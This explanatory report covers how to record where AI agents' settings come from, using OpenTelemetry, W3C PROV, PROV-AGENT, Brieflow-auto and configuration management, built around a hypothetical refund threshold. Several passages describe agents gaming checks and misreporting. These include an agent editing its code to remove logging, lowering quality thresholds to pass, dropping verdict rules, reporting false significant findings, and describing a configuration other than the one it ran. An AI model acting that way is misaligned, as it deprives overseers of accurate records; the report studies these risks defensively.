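Traces record the model requested and the model that answered in separate fields because they can differ. In the documentation's example, the first is "gpt-4" and the second is the dated version "gpt-4-0613". With the second field, an auditor can tell which version answered even if the general name points to a new version every few months, but not whether the provider changed the model and kept the dated name.

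The conventions include a field for the request's temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. If the shop's code doesn't set a temperature, the provider's default applies, and the recording software has no value to copy from the request. A trace can therefore have every recommended field and still lack a default inherited from the provider.

The conventions are still changing. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository, where they are labeled "Development". The project had made no official release from it by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post on the software vendor TrueFoundry's blog. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes a format for evidence about agent runs, notes that the provider field had a different name in earlier revisions. Recording libraries that used version 1.36.0 or older are supposed to keep doing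 so by default, and users can switch to the newer names with an environment variable. The field names in a trace can therefore be an inherited default too, and an auditor who searches only for the new name may miss older traces.

### Prompts are off by default

The grading prompt is in the opt-in group. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, recording libraries should not save instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because this text is often long and may contain personal data. The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in, so a default trace of the March claim would show that the worker had looked up an order, but not which order or what it found.

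A team that wants to keep the prompt text can save it on the span, but OpenTelemetry considers this suitable mainly for systems not yet in production. For live systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference on the span. In April, the conventions had no standard way to write that reference, only a note to add one. An auditor may therefore need the team's own documentation to find the prompt for a given span.

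Saved text can also differ from what the model received. The conventions allow recording libraries to filter or shorten messages, and they let a team add a function that edits the text before the library saves it, for example to remove a customer's address. An auditor could mistake the edited text for the real prompt. The shop could prevent this by also saving a hash of the text it sent, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The auditor could then check whether the judge had received exactly the wording that somebody reviewed.

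OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which now marks all its fields as moved to a new repository, lists a prompt's name and an agent's version but no prompt version. A team can use the agent's version instead if it raises that number whenever anyone edits a prompt. If an engineer fixes one sentence of a prompt on a live server without changing the number, two different prompts will have the same label.

### Scores without thresholds

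OpenTelemetry also has a standard record for evaluation results, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines. For the March claim it might hold:

- the name of the metric, "refund policy fit"
- the score, 0.72
- a label, "pass"
- the judge's explanation
- an identifier for the response that the judge scored

The record also has an error field, so an unreadable reply from the judge doesn't have to be recorded as a score of 0. But it has no standard field for the threshold, the judge's version or the grading prompt. If the judge is a language model, its call can have its own span with the model's name, and the auditor then has to match that span to the record.

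If the trace doesn't record the threshold, the auditor can only estimate it from the scores that passed and failed, and even a precise estimate doesn't show where the number came from. A pass at 0.72 shows that the threshold was 0.72 or lower. All the claims from that day could narrow the range. If the lowest score to pass was 0.70 and the highest to fail was 0.69, the threshold was above 0.69 and no higher than 0.70. With only five claims, the lowest pass might be 0.81 and the highest fail 0.55, which fits almost any plausible setting.

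Teams can add custom fields, and one of these could record that the value in force was 0.7. But a team is unlikely to add a field for a number it doesn't know is there. Routing has the same gap, because the standard operations include running an agent and executing a tool but not choosing a model. The shop would have to define its own fields for the router's score and threshold.

### What commercial tracing tools add

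Several companies offer tools that combine traces with a history of prompts. In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026), Quessadda-Vial, who works at the consulting firm PwC, rates five of these tools on 19 capabilities. The table shows seven of the ratings.

| Capability | LangSmith | Langfuse | Helicone | Braintrust | PromptLayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
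| Origin of prompts | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Deployment state | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Evaluation workflows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Replay of a run | Yes | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Unchangeable snapshot of a configuration | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dependencies between settings and components | No | No | No | No | No |

All five keep prompt versions, which are not on the OpenTelemetry list. Langfuse also lets developers link a prompt's revisions to traces and evaluation results. With such a link, the auditor could look up which version of the grading prompt the judge received in March.

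The tools all lack the same eight capabilities, including the two in the last rows of the table. This finding should be read with caution because the eight describe the kind of configuration model that Quessadda-Vial proposes in the same paper. A "No" also means only that a tool doesn't offer the capability as a main feature, so a team might be able to build it with custom fields. Still, the refund threshold example is consistent with the rating, because the threshold isn't part of any prompt. If a library upgrade raised the default from 0.7 to 0.75, a tool that tracked only prompts would show the same version before and after.

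### Entities, activities and agents

W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes the past in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data or another object, such as a draft, a score or a settings file. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, such as scoring a draft. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software, including an AI agent, that is responsible for an activity or entity.

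PROV connects these with named relations, which mostly point backwards in time, from a result to what it came from. The main ones are:

| Relation | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to an entity it took in | The scoring took in the draft |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to the activity that produced it | The scoring produced the 0.72 |
| wasInformedBy | An activity to another whose output it relied on | The payment check relied on the scoring |
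| wasDerivedFrom | An entity to an earlier entity it came from | The second draft came from the first |
| wasAttributedTo | An entity to the responsible agent | The worker was responsible for the draft |
| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to the responsible agent | The worker was responsible for the drafting |

Together the statements form a graph that a person or program can search in both directions. An auditor can trace a payment back to the draft and the order record, or trace a faulty entity forward to everything that depended on it, as researchers would have liked to do with the brain maps made by the faulty AFNI program.

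*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) points out that PROV and OpenTelemetry specify what software should capture but do not guarantee that someone can later reconstruct a decision from the resulting record. A PROV graph will be missing anything the software did not record.

### PROV-AGENT and the metal printer

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues added classes to PROV for the parts of an AI agent. AIAgent is a kind of PROV agent. The activities include AgentTool, for one execution of a tool, and AIModelInvocation, for one call to a model. Prompts and responses are entities, and an AIModel record holds the model's name, provider and parameters. The same graph also includes ordinary computing tasks and their data, so it can connect an agent's decision to the sensor reading that led to it.

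The researchers built this into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. It works with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which programs offer tools to AI agents, and captures the data in four steps:

1. When the server that offers the tools starts, the software creates an AIAgent record with an identifier and a name.
2. The developer puts a decorator on each tool. A decorator is a line of code above a function that adds behaviour to it. Here, it saves the function's inputs and outputs every time the function runs.
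3. Inside the tool, the developer puts the language model in a wrapper called FlowceptLLM. For every call, the wrapper saves the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and parameters such as temperature.
4. The software links the tool's execution to the model calls it relied on.

Once a developer has added the wrapper, it saves prompts automatically, whereas OpenTelemetry does not save them by default. Automatic saving is easier to justify in a laboratory than in a business that handles customers' addresses.

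The test case came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers are developing an automated process for printing metal parts. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it. A physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next layers, and an analysis routine scores the options. An agent then uses GPT-4o to choose one, based on the scores, its earlier decisions and guidance from users. Since each decision feeds into the next, a mistake on layer 2 can affect every later layer, possibly thousands of them.

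A researcher who finds a strange decision on layer 2 can use the graph to retrieve the prompt and response behind it, trace the data back to the sensor, or list the later decisions it influenced. Souza and colleagues demonstrated five such queries and described the evaluation as preliminary. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the real one because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation wasn't finished. The queries show that the graph can hold the answers, but not how often it would help someone find the cause of a real fault.

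The implementation records only the ID and name of the agent itself. The underlying data model can also store the version-control state of models and tools, along with further configuration parameters. An auditor needs these details because all of an agent's settings can change while its name stays the same.

The decorator can also miss thresholds, because it saves only a function's inputs and outputs. Suppose the refund shop's payment check takes a score as its only input and gets the 0.7 threshold from the grading library. The decorator would save the score, 0.72, and the result, "pay", which is no more than an OpenTelemetry evaluation record would hold. If a developer rewrote the function to take the threshold as an input, the decorator would save 0.7 as well, but the record still wouldn't show that the number was a library default.

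### The refund threshold as PROV statements

The table gives the threshold's history in simplified PROV notation. The grading library's version number, 2.3, is invented. The last column shows whether an ordinary trace would contain the same information.

| Statement | Meaning | In an ordinary trace? |
|---|---|---|
| used(payment check, score 0.72) | The check read the judge's score | Yes, as an evaluation result |
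| wasGeneratedBy(decision to pay, payment check) | The check led to the payment | Usually, from the order of the steps |
| used(payment check, threshold 0.7) | The check compared the score with 0.7 | Only if the team added a field |
| wasGeneratedBy(threshold 0.7, loading of settings) | The software settled on 0.7 when it started | No |
| wasDerivedFrom(threshold 0.7, default in library 2.3) | The library supplied the number | No |
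| wasAttributedTo(default in library 2.3, library's developers) | The library's developers chose it | No |
| wasAssociatedWith(installation of library 2.3, shop's engineer) | An engineer installed the library | No |

An auditor can answer the first question, which value was in force, from a trace that includes the third statement. Answering the second, where that value came from, requires the fifth statement, wasDerivedFrom, which identifies the layer that supplied the value. Nothing else in the table can replace it. A record that the loading of settings *used* all four layers, from the start command down to the library, would be true but wouldn't show which of them supplied the number.

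The loading software has to save that statement when it chooses a value, because afterwards the program holds only the number. If the engineer who ran the Friday batch had typed 0.7 into the start command instead of 0.6, the payment check would have used the same number as on any other day, and the traces would look the same even though the number came from a person's decision rather than a default.

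The last two statements identify the people responsible for the default and for the installation. No statement identifies anyone at the shop who approved 0.7 as a rule for paying out money, and the shop would have to record explicitly that no one did.

### Influence, support and the level of detail

PROV's main relations describe how one thing led to another, but not whether the first was a good reason for the second. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent provenance, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

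Suppose the worker reads a delivery record that shows a signature and then drafts a refund for a lost parcel. The signature contradicts the draft, but the PROV graph records only that the drafting used the delivery record. The graph would look the same if the record had supported the draft by showing that the parcel never arrived. Wang and colleagues therefore include support and contradiction among the nine relations they define. They add a "candidate" link where the trace shows only that content may have passed from a source to a claim. A person or another judge model still has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

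A perfect chain from the threshold back to library 2.3 therefore explains why the shop paid at 0.72, but it isn't evidence that 0.7 was a sensible threshold.

The survey also treats granularity, the level of detail in a trace, as a choice for the designer. PROV's relations work at any level. The shop could save its threshold in several ways:

- Once a day. This would miss the Friday batch.
- Each time the program starts. This would catch the batch, which had its own start command, but would miss a change in a program that reloads its settings while running.
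- With every claim. This would catch both.

Under the third option, the shop can save each distinct set of values once, as an entity, and give every claim a reference to the set that applied, rather than copying the whole configuration thousands of times. Recording the evidence for each sentence of a draft would be even more detailed and take more work, but it wouldn't reveal anything more about the threshold.

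Wang and colleagues found few systems that combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as debugging, safety and audit. No benchmark in their catalogue tests a complete chain. They assembled the survey by following citations from 15 starting works and don't claim it is exhaustive, so they may have missed better systems.

### Capture inside the program and observation from outside

PROV-AGENT's decorator and wrapper run inside the agent's program, so they can record values that are never written to a file or sent over a network. But they record only the functions that a developer has marked. A tool without the decorator is left out, and the graph may not show the omission. If the agent can edit its own code, it could remove the decorator.

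*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer. Its agent can write files and run commands, and the surrounding application records these actions in a log. Each line gives the tool and its inputs, the time, the model in use, and the files read or written, with a hash of each file's contents. The agent has no tool for writing to the log, so that the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account. It might still be able to alter the log by running commands, since the log is on the same computer, so an auditor would also want protection such as a hash chain, which makes later changes detectable.

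An outside observer often has to work out what happened. If the agent runs a script, the application sees the command but not what the script does to each file, so it compares the folder before and after. It then labels the link between the step and each file:

- *Observed* means that the tool named the file, or that the comparison showed a change which no neighbouring step could explain.
- *Inferred* means that the comparison showed a change, but a neighbouring step might have caused it.
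- *Declared* means that only the model asserted the link. The application never upgrades this label.

The application also marks any step where it reaches a limit, so an auditor can tell that the record of that step is incomplete. For example, it compares at most 20,000 files and shortens tool inputs longer than 4 kilobytes, so the record might keep only part of a long prompt passed to a tool.

K-Dense BYOK would be poor at catching the refund threshold. Comparing 0.72 with 0.7 changes no file, and the log doesn't yet capture the software environment, including the versions of installed libraries. In a test on 20 research tasks, K-Dense BYOK delivered a record of its environment every time, but the agent wrote those records itself. An auditor could use them to trace a value to a library default, but would be relying on the agent's own account, which the log was meant to make unnecessary.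 Brueckner and colleagues call closing this gap their most important remaining work and point to older tools that observe which libraries a program loads. They ran and scored the test themselves, and it didn't measure how accurate the log or its labels were.

Intercepting network traffic captures prompts exactly as they were sent. Willison read Claude Code's prompts this way, and the refund shop could save its grading prompt by the same method. The traffic would not include the threshold, because the shop's own software applies it after the judge replies.

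Neither approach reliably captures reasons. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that OpenTelemetry and PROV-AGENT weren't designed to record an agent's reasoning, and that saved states aren't, in general, enough to reconstruct it faithfully. K-Dense BYOK has the agent write its reasons in a notebook as it works. Brueckner and colleagues keep this notebook apart from the observed log because a model's explanation of its own reasoning is unreliable.

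The shop needs code inside the program to save the threshold and its source, and a log outside the program that the agent can't edit. It could also use the three labels for the threshold's source. If the loading software saved the source in March, the link to library 2.3 is observed. If the auditor finds in September that version 2.3 was installed, its default was 0.7 and no surviving file contains another value, the link is inferred, since someone may have typed 0.7 into a start command that no longer exists. If an engineer remembers that the team never changed the default, the link is declared.

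## Recording the source of every parameter in Brieflow-auto

Brieflow-auto, a scaffold for analysing microscope images, records where its settings came from, which the refund shop does not do. Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis*, describe it as a Claude Code plugin through which a coding agent runs Brieflow, an existing analysis pipeline. The plugin stores each value with a label for its source.

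### The pipeline and its settings

Brieflow analyses optical pooled screens, experiments that link genes to the appearance and behaviour of cells. Researchers make genetic changes in a mixed population of cells and tag each change with a barcode, a short sequence that identifies it. They photograph the cells, then read the barcodes over several more rounds of imaging. The software has to find the bright spots in these images, read a barcode from each one and match it to the right cell.

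Many of the settings in this process are evaluative criteria. In one comparison, *Brieflow* (Di Bernardo, Kern and colleagues, 2026) used a spot threshold of 400 brightness units. If the threshold is too high, the software misses real barcodes, and if it is too low, it reads noise. More readings are not always better. A second method of finding spots produced more readings per image tile than the standard method (13,344 against 9,486), but a smaller share matched a known barcode (57.6% against 71.8%). Both methods assigned about two thirds of the cells to a single gene.

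When people run Brieflow by hand, they choose values in notebooks, which save them to a configuration file. According to Brieflow's *Config Glossary*, this file holds all the parameters for a run. An auditor can look up a value there but can't tell how anyone chose it. For example, Di Bernardo, Kern and colleagues normalised their signals by the median because this best corrected interference between the letters A and C. Their paper gives that reason, but a configuration file would contain only the method.

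### The interview and the launch review

The researcher gives Brieflow-auto the raw images, a table that matches barcodes to genes, and a written description of the experiment, including the cell type and the chemistry. If a plate or an imaging round is missing, the setup program reports it instead of guessing.

An interview then covers 212 settings. The agent fills in what it can and asks the researcher only for facts that no other source supplies. Each resolved value gets one of five source labels:

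| Source | How the value arose | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | A person supplied it | Ask that person, or consult the lab's notes |
| Experiment description | The agent took it from the written description | Compare it with the description |
| Lab default | The lab already had a standard value | Find out who set it, and for what kind of experiment |
| Data probe | The software inspected the data | Run the probe again on the same files |
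| Parameter sweep | The agent tried several values and kept one | Look at the scores of the values it rejected |

An auditor learns more from these labels than from the file names Git prints, because the same file can contain both a lab default and a sweep result.

After the interview, the researcher gets a launch review that lists every value with its source, any gaps, and the computing resources the run will need. The run can't start until the researcher approves it. One approval covers the whole list, so it is weak evidence that the researcher thought about any particular number. The agent also keeps tuning after launch, so the researcher may have approved only a range for some settings.

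Interview records survive for two screens. In one, the agent asked 6 questions and the researcher supplied 14 values; in the other, it asked 9 questions and the researcher supplied 12. People directly supplied less than 7% of the settings. Di Bernardo and colleagues count only these values as involving a person. That count is narrow, because a researcher also wrote the experiment description and somebody in the lab presumably chose the defaults.

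### Four steps for each module

Brieflow has seven modules, which run from converting the images to grouping genes with similar effects. Brieflow-auto takes each module through the same cycle:

1. **Configure.** The agent fills in the module's notebook from the interview and sweeps the adjustable settings on sample images.
2. **Validate.** A script compares the settings with the pipeline's code and rejects any that would make it fail. This takes seconds, whereas a bad value might otherwise waste hours of computing.
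3. **Run.** A monitor watches the jobs and handles a few known problems. If a job runs out of memory, for example, the monitor gives it more and resumes it. Any unfamiliar failure stops the run.
4. **Check.** A quality gate compares the module's results with set thresholds. If the module fails, the run pauses for review.

Scripts check the state of the run, including whether a module has finished or a value is acceptable. In the team's experience, agents failed mainly because they lost track of that state, and written instructions didn't prevent it.

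Important choices also go into a decision journal, which marks each one as automatic, an agent judgment or a researcher decision. Giving a job more memory within a fixed limit is automatic, picking one of two candidate values is an agent judgment, and approving the launch is a researcher decision. An auditor can learn from the source label "parameter sweep" how a number arose, and from the journal entry "agent judgment" that no person chose between the candidates. An auditor with little time could start with the agent judgments.

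The auditor would still need to compare the journal with the sweep's saved scores. The same applies to experiment trackers, which log the settings of each run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, explains that a tracker can log the true configuration while the agent describes a different one, and that the mismatch surfaces only if someone compares the two.

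### Why the agent may not change quality thresholds

The agent may tune parameters within ranges the developers set in a defaults file. During a run, it may not edit the pipeline's code, change a quality threshold, or guess a fact that only the researcher knows. Di Bernardo and colleagues want the scientific method and the acceptance criteria to stay under the researcher's control. If the agent could lower a threshold, it could get a failing module through the gate without improving the analysis.

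An experiment in social science supports this caution. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, it concluded in 10% of its runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told it to look for supporting results, that share rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Claude Code had usually omitted the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, rather than loosening it. A script that always applies the same threshold would prevent this omission.

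Tuning is still risky when the threshold is fixed. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant one 54% to 98% of the time. Even a modest search can raise the rate of false findings. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven models could revise their analysis over ten rounds while seeing the results. They found false effects in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, where 5% would be expected. When they had to fix each round's analysis before seeing that round's data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%.

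Brieflow's agent tunes image settings rather than searching for significant results, so these rates don't apply to it. But the setting that scores best in a sweep on a few image tiles may have done so partly by chance, and may do less well on the rest. A sweep record that is useful to an auditor would therefore include every value the agent tried, the score for each and the tiles they were tested on.

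The quality thresholds need a recorded source too. The guide for adapting Brieflow-auto to other pipelines includes them among the policies that each group sets from its own experience. Keeping them away from the agent protects them during a run but doesn't explain why a group chose them.

### Results from five reanalyses

Di Bernardo and colleagues reran five screens that researchers had analysed by hand. They counted usable cells, meaning those the software had confidently assigned to a single gene.

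| Rerun | Usable cells, by hand | Usable cells, Brieflow-auto | Change | Interview record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damavand | 11.08 million | 11.51 million | +3.8% | Survives |
| Jannu | 1.43 million | 1.49 million | +4.4% | Survives |
| Snowdon | 6.76 million | 8.16 million | +20.6% | Missing |
| Kazbek | 2.22 million | 2.74 million | +23.4% | Missing |
| Matterhorn | 2.19 million | 3.04 million | +39.2% | Missing |

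As the researchers point out, these figures measure yield, not accuracy. A looser setting can produce more assignments by including wrong ones. The extra readings were probably not just noise, because the share of readings that matched a known barcode rose by 2.4 and 11.6 percentage points in the two pairs where both analyses had recorded it. But the software can still assign a correctly read barcode to the neighbouring cell.

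It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the agent. The code for reading and assigning barcodes was the same in both analyses, but the team had changed other parts of Brieflow in the meantime. The researchers say experiments to separate the two effects and checks of precision are still to be done.

The interview records are missing for the three screens with the largest gains, so an auditor can't use them to check whether Matterhorn's extra 857,000 cells came from a sweep, a lab default or a researcher's answer. The team offers the decision journals and notebooks on request, and these may fill part of the gap. But the developers lost some of their records during the project, so a system for recording sources also needs a way to preserve them.

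The study didn't test whether source records help an audit, for example by asking an outsider to use the files to find which setting had caused a strange result. The closest measurement concerns checks during a run. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a system that makes a data-analysis agent declare its choices in a structured form and compares them with the data seen so far. If a complete list of countries contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States". Over 1,054 tasks, RADAR gave a plausible but wrong answer without warning 289 times, compared with 405 for an existing agent. RADAR also searches the data differently, so structured records account for only part of the improvement. Checking a choice while the agent can still correct itself is also easier than investigating it six months later.

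### What the labels leave out

Brieflow-auto starts from a list of settings, which makes its record more complete than a log of choices. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) showed the weakness of such a log with JutulGPT, an agent that sets up simulations of oil reservoirs. A user told JutulGPT to state all its assumptions. It asked about porosity, viscosity and much else, but never mentioned that the simulator's default fluids were compressible, an assumption it had made by calling a function with that default.

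A second agent then rebuilt the model from the first agent's technical report. The report didn't mention compressibility, so the second agent set it to zero. In its simulation, water sank quickly beneath the oil and ran along the bottom layer, whereas the original had shown a mixed pattern. Lie and colleagues write, "A choice that was never made cannot appear in an assumption log." They suggest a checklist of everything a configuration leaves to defaults, which is close to what Brieflow-auto's 212 rows provide. A default set in Brieflow's own code would still have no row. To find it, an auditor would need the exact pipeline version, which Brieflow-auto also records.

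Some of the 212 rows have no resolved source. Di Bernardo and colleagues label them "unassigned in template" and give fixed output paths as an example. An output path is unlikely to matter to an auditor, but a threshold that came with the template could get the same label, and the auditor couldn't tell the two apart from the label alone.

"Lab default" is more informative but doesn't explain why the lab chose the value. Someone may have tested it carefully on similar cells, or a former student may have typed a round number that everyone has copied since. On one screen, Brieflow-auto replaced hand-set diameters of 15 pixels for cell nuclei and 45 for whole cells with measured values of 13.97 and 42.14. The old numbers look like estimates, but they don't show whether anyone had checked them. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of data practices at the GlueX particle-physics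 experiment, warns that a commonly copied command "does not establish scientific authority". It recommends that any workflow an agent can run have an owner with authority over it. A lab default could likewise be recorded with an owner, a date and a sentence explaining the choice.

The code can also be faulty even when the settings are correct and perfectly labeled. When the team tried Brieflow-auto on a drug screen that Brieflow wasn't designed for, 6 of the 11 kinds of problem they list raised no error. In one, the software summed the results for whole columns of a plate instead of reporting each well. The team found it by auditing the quality outputs, not by checking where the settings came from.

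### The refund threshold in a source table

The refund shop could keep a similar table. The last column is an addition to Brieflow-auto's scheme.

| Setting | Value | Source | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment threshold, live server | 0.7 | Default in grading library 2.3 | None |
| Payment threshold, Friday batch | 0.6 | Engineer, in the start command | To clear a backlog |
| Routing threshold | 0.22 | Calculated from 2,000 claims in November | To send 30% of claims to the strong model |
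| Extra attempts after a low score | 1 | Not resolved | None |

None of Brieflow-auto's five labels fits the first row. The closest is "lab default", but if the shop wrote "shop default" beside 0.7, an auditor would reasonably assume that someone there had adopted the number and might spend days looking for the decision. The shop needs a separate label for values that come with outside software. Before the system started paying claims, reviewers could also use that label to find the settings that nobody at the shop had chosen, and the finance department could decide whether 0.7 was acceptable.

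## Recording the configuration of each release and each run

The refund shop's source table goes out of date with the next release, and another company's table would have different rows. Two proposals from 2026 address these problems. Gertler and colleagues want a common description that fits any scaffold, with separate records for each release and each run. Quessadda-Vial proposes Agentic Configuration Management (ACM), which keeps every version of every part and tracks which parts depend on which, so that a team can see what an edit affects.

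### Eight components

Gertler and colleagues divide a scaffold by function, so that the same headings fit products with very different code. The last column applies their scheme to the refund system, with a few invented details.

| Component | What it controls | In the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides up a task, and when it stops | The router and the limit of one extra attempt |
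| Context and memory | What the model sees and what it keeps between steps | The claim and the order record |
| Tool and action interfaces | The actions available to the agent | The order lookup |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | The worker's instructions and the refund policy |
| Sandboxing | Technical limits on files, networks and processes | The worker can reach the order database but not the payroll |
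| Permission model | Which actions are automatic, need approval or are forbidden | The worker may draft a refund but not pay it |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the output, and records of behaviour | The judge, the grading prompt, the 0.7 threshold and the trace |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Retries after faults, time limits and saved progress | The time limit on an order lookup |

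A component qualified if it recurred across systems, could fail separately from the others, and plausibly affected capability, safety, auditability or cost. Sandboxing and permissions are separate components because an agent can stay inside its sandbox and still delete a file it had no authority to delete, and approval rules can't contain a process that has escaped the sandbox. A description that combined the two into a single "security layer" wouldn't show which of these failures a system was exposed to.

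The evidence for the eight components comes from coding agents, and Gertler and colleagues treat their use elsewhere as a hypothesis. The refund threshold is hard to classify. It belongs under verification because it is part of a check on the draft, but it also determines whether the system may pay, which resembles a permission. Two companies could reasonably classify it differently. Inconsistent classification by independent researchers is one of the proposal's stated grounds for revising the list.

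### Five records

The format separates what a developer releases from what happens in a particular run. It has five records:

1. **What ships.** The shop's release contains certain prompts, a router and a threshold of 0.7.
2. **What may change.** An engineer may override the threshold when starting a batch, but the worker agent may not.
3. **The configuration at the start of the run.** For the Friday batch, the threshold is 0.6.
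4. **Material changes during the run.** If someone lowers the threshold halfway through, this record shows it.
5. **The state at the end.** This holds the final configuration, the outcome and references to any files kept.

A change is material if it alters the configuration of any of the eight components, the model paired with the scaffold, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. The entry for a material change records the old and new values, or references to stored copies. It also records who or what requested the change, its authorisation, how long it applied and whether anyone reversed it.

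This definition has no minimum size, so correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt counts. The log will be longer, but nobody has to guess in advance which edits matter. An edit that matters can look minor at first, as the sentence that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 probably did.

An auditor can compare the records to find overrides and gaps in the log. For the Friday batch, the release record has 0.7 and the start record has 0.6, so someone overrode the threshold before the run began. If a run starts at 0.7 and ends at 0.6 with no change recorded in between, the log is incomplete. But if someone lowers the threshold for an hour and then restores it, the start and end records match, and only the record of changes can show that it was lowered.

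Gertler and colleagues filled in the format for a hypothetical configuration of Claude Code, using its public documentation. The entry pairs release 2.0, from 29 September 2025, with the model Sonnet 4.5. It has details for all the release-level fields, but the three run-level fields, for the start, the changes and the end, are marked "not natively emitted" because Claude Code doesn't produce these records by itself. An auditor can partly reconstruct the changes from session logs, file comparisons and permission events. A full record would also include the requester, the authorisation, the duration and any reversal.

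A team can build some of this itself. Claude Code can run a command, called a hook, when a certain event occurs, and Anthropic documents an optional hook for configuration changes. This hook runs when an editor or another program modifies a settings or skills file during a session, and it can log or block the change. Because it responds to file changes, it wouldn't catch a value typed into a start command, such as the 0.6 on Friday, which would need a start record.

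### Versions, baselines and links

In ACM, every prompt, model, tool, policy and other configurable part is a configuration item. Each edit to an item creates a new revision with its own identifier and hash, and the old revision is kept. A release baseline is a fixed list of exact revisions. If the shop's March baseline lists revision 4 of the grading prompt, it still does after somebody writes revision 5. The records of each run identify the revisions it used, so an auditor could trace the claim of 3 March to the wording the judge was configured to receive.

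The baseline is only as complete as its list of items. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists prompts, runtime images, tools, permissions and approval policies as things a baseline can include. A team that used those five as a checklist could easily leave out a threshold.

ACM also records typed links between items. The type determines what happens when something changes:

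- A *blocking* link passes the impact on, and the dependent item may be unusable until someone has reviewed it.
- A *warning* link passes the impact on as a notice.
- An *informational* link stays in the record but passes nothing on.
- A link with the policy *none* also passes nothing on.

Each item has one of three impact states, in rising order: none, local (someone edited this item) and propagated (something it depends on changed). The software then works in rounds. In each round it calculates, for every item v,

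new state of v = the highest of v's initial state and whatever its incoming links pass on.

It stops when a round changes nothing.

### An edit to the grading prompt

Suppose an engineer adds a sentence to the grading prompt, telling the judge to be stricter about late claims. The shop has recorded seven items: the grading prompt, the judge, the threshold, the payment check, the tool that sends the payment, the router and the worker. All the links in this example are blocking.

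| Round | Newly marked items | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Grading prompt (local) | The engineer edited it |
| 1 | Judge (propagated) | It uses the grading prompt |
| 2 | Threshold and payment check (propagated) | The threshold has to suit this judge, and the check reads the judge's score |
| 3 | Payment tool (propagated) | It sends money only if the payment check passes |
| 4 | None | The process stops |

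A developer who looked only at direct dependents would have found the judge and missed the other three. The threshold is marked because the shop recorded a link to it from the judge. Without that link, the payment check and the payment tool would still be marked, but no one would be prompted to check whether 0.7 still suited a stricter judge. An automatic import is unlikely to supply such a link, because the code doesn't record that the number was meant for that judge.

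The router and the worker stay unmarked, although a stricter judge will send more drafts back to the worker. The marks show only which parts of the configuration depend on the prompt, not how the workload will change or how many customers will get their money.

The process always ends, even if the links form a loop, because an item's state can only rise, and at most twice. Seven items can therefore have at most 14 rises in total. Quessadda-Vial proves that the order in which the software processes the items does not affect the result. The proof assumes that no link creates an impact where there was none, and that a higher incoming state never produces a lower outgoing one.

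A marked item needs review but isn't necessarily broken. Once the states have settled, a separate rule determines whether each item is eligible for use, restricted or blocked. The organisation has to write that rule, so ACM can identify the threshold as affected but can't determine whether the shop should stop paying claims.

Old test results need a review as well. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of agents that redesign a battery's cooling plate. If the geometry changes while a simulation is running, the results remain a true record of the old geometry, but nobody may use them as evidence for the new one without a fresh evaluation. Similarly, if the shop had tested revision 4 of its grading prompt on several thousand forbidden claims, it couldn't use the result to approve revision 5. ACM also ties evidence to an exact revision.

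### Tests on three frameworks

Quessadda-Vial wrote a working version of ACM and tested it with three toolkits for building agents. In LangGraph, a developer lays out the steps as a graph. CrewAI organises agents by roles and tasks, and the OpenAI Agents SDK lets one agent hand work to another. For each toolkit, an adapter translates the native configuration into ACM items and links, and the same program then analyses all three.

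The main test consisted of 27 scenarios, such as a missing reference, a new prompt revision and a refused attempt to gain permissions. All 27 passed, but the three that an auditor of a live system would care about most did so with documented departures from the plan. Two of these involved a change during a run, one authorised and the other undeclared, and a separate layer had to supply part of the explanation of how the running system differed from its baseline. In the third, a prompt had drifted from its recorded version, and the software reported the mismatch as a separate result instead of as drift.

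A second test measured how far changes spread through a configuration with 11 items and 13 links. Small and medium changes affected two items, and a change of model affected five. The results were bound to be identical for all three toolkits because the translated dependencies were equivalent. In a larger example with 13 items and 18 links, ACM found all nine affected items, while a search for direct dependents found six. The three that the search missed were workflows that depended on the changed model through another item.

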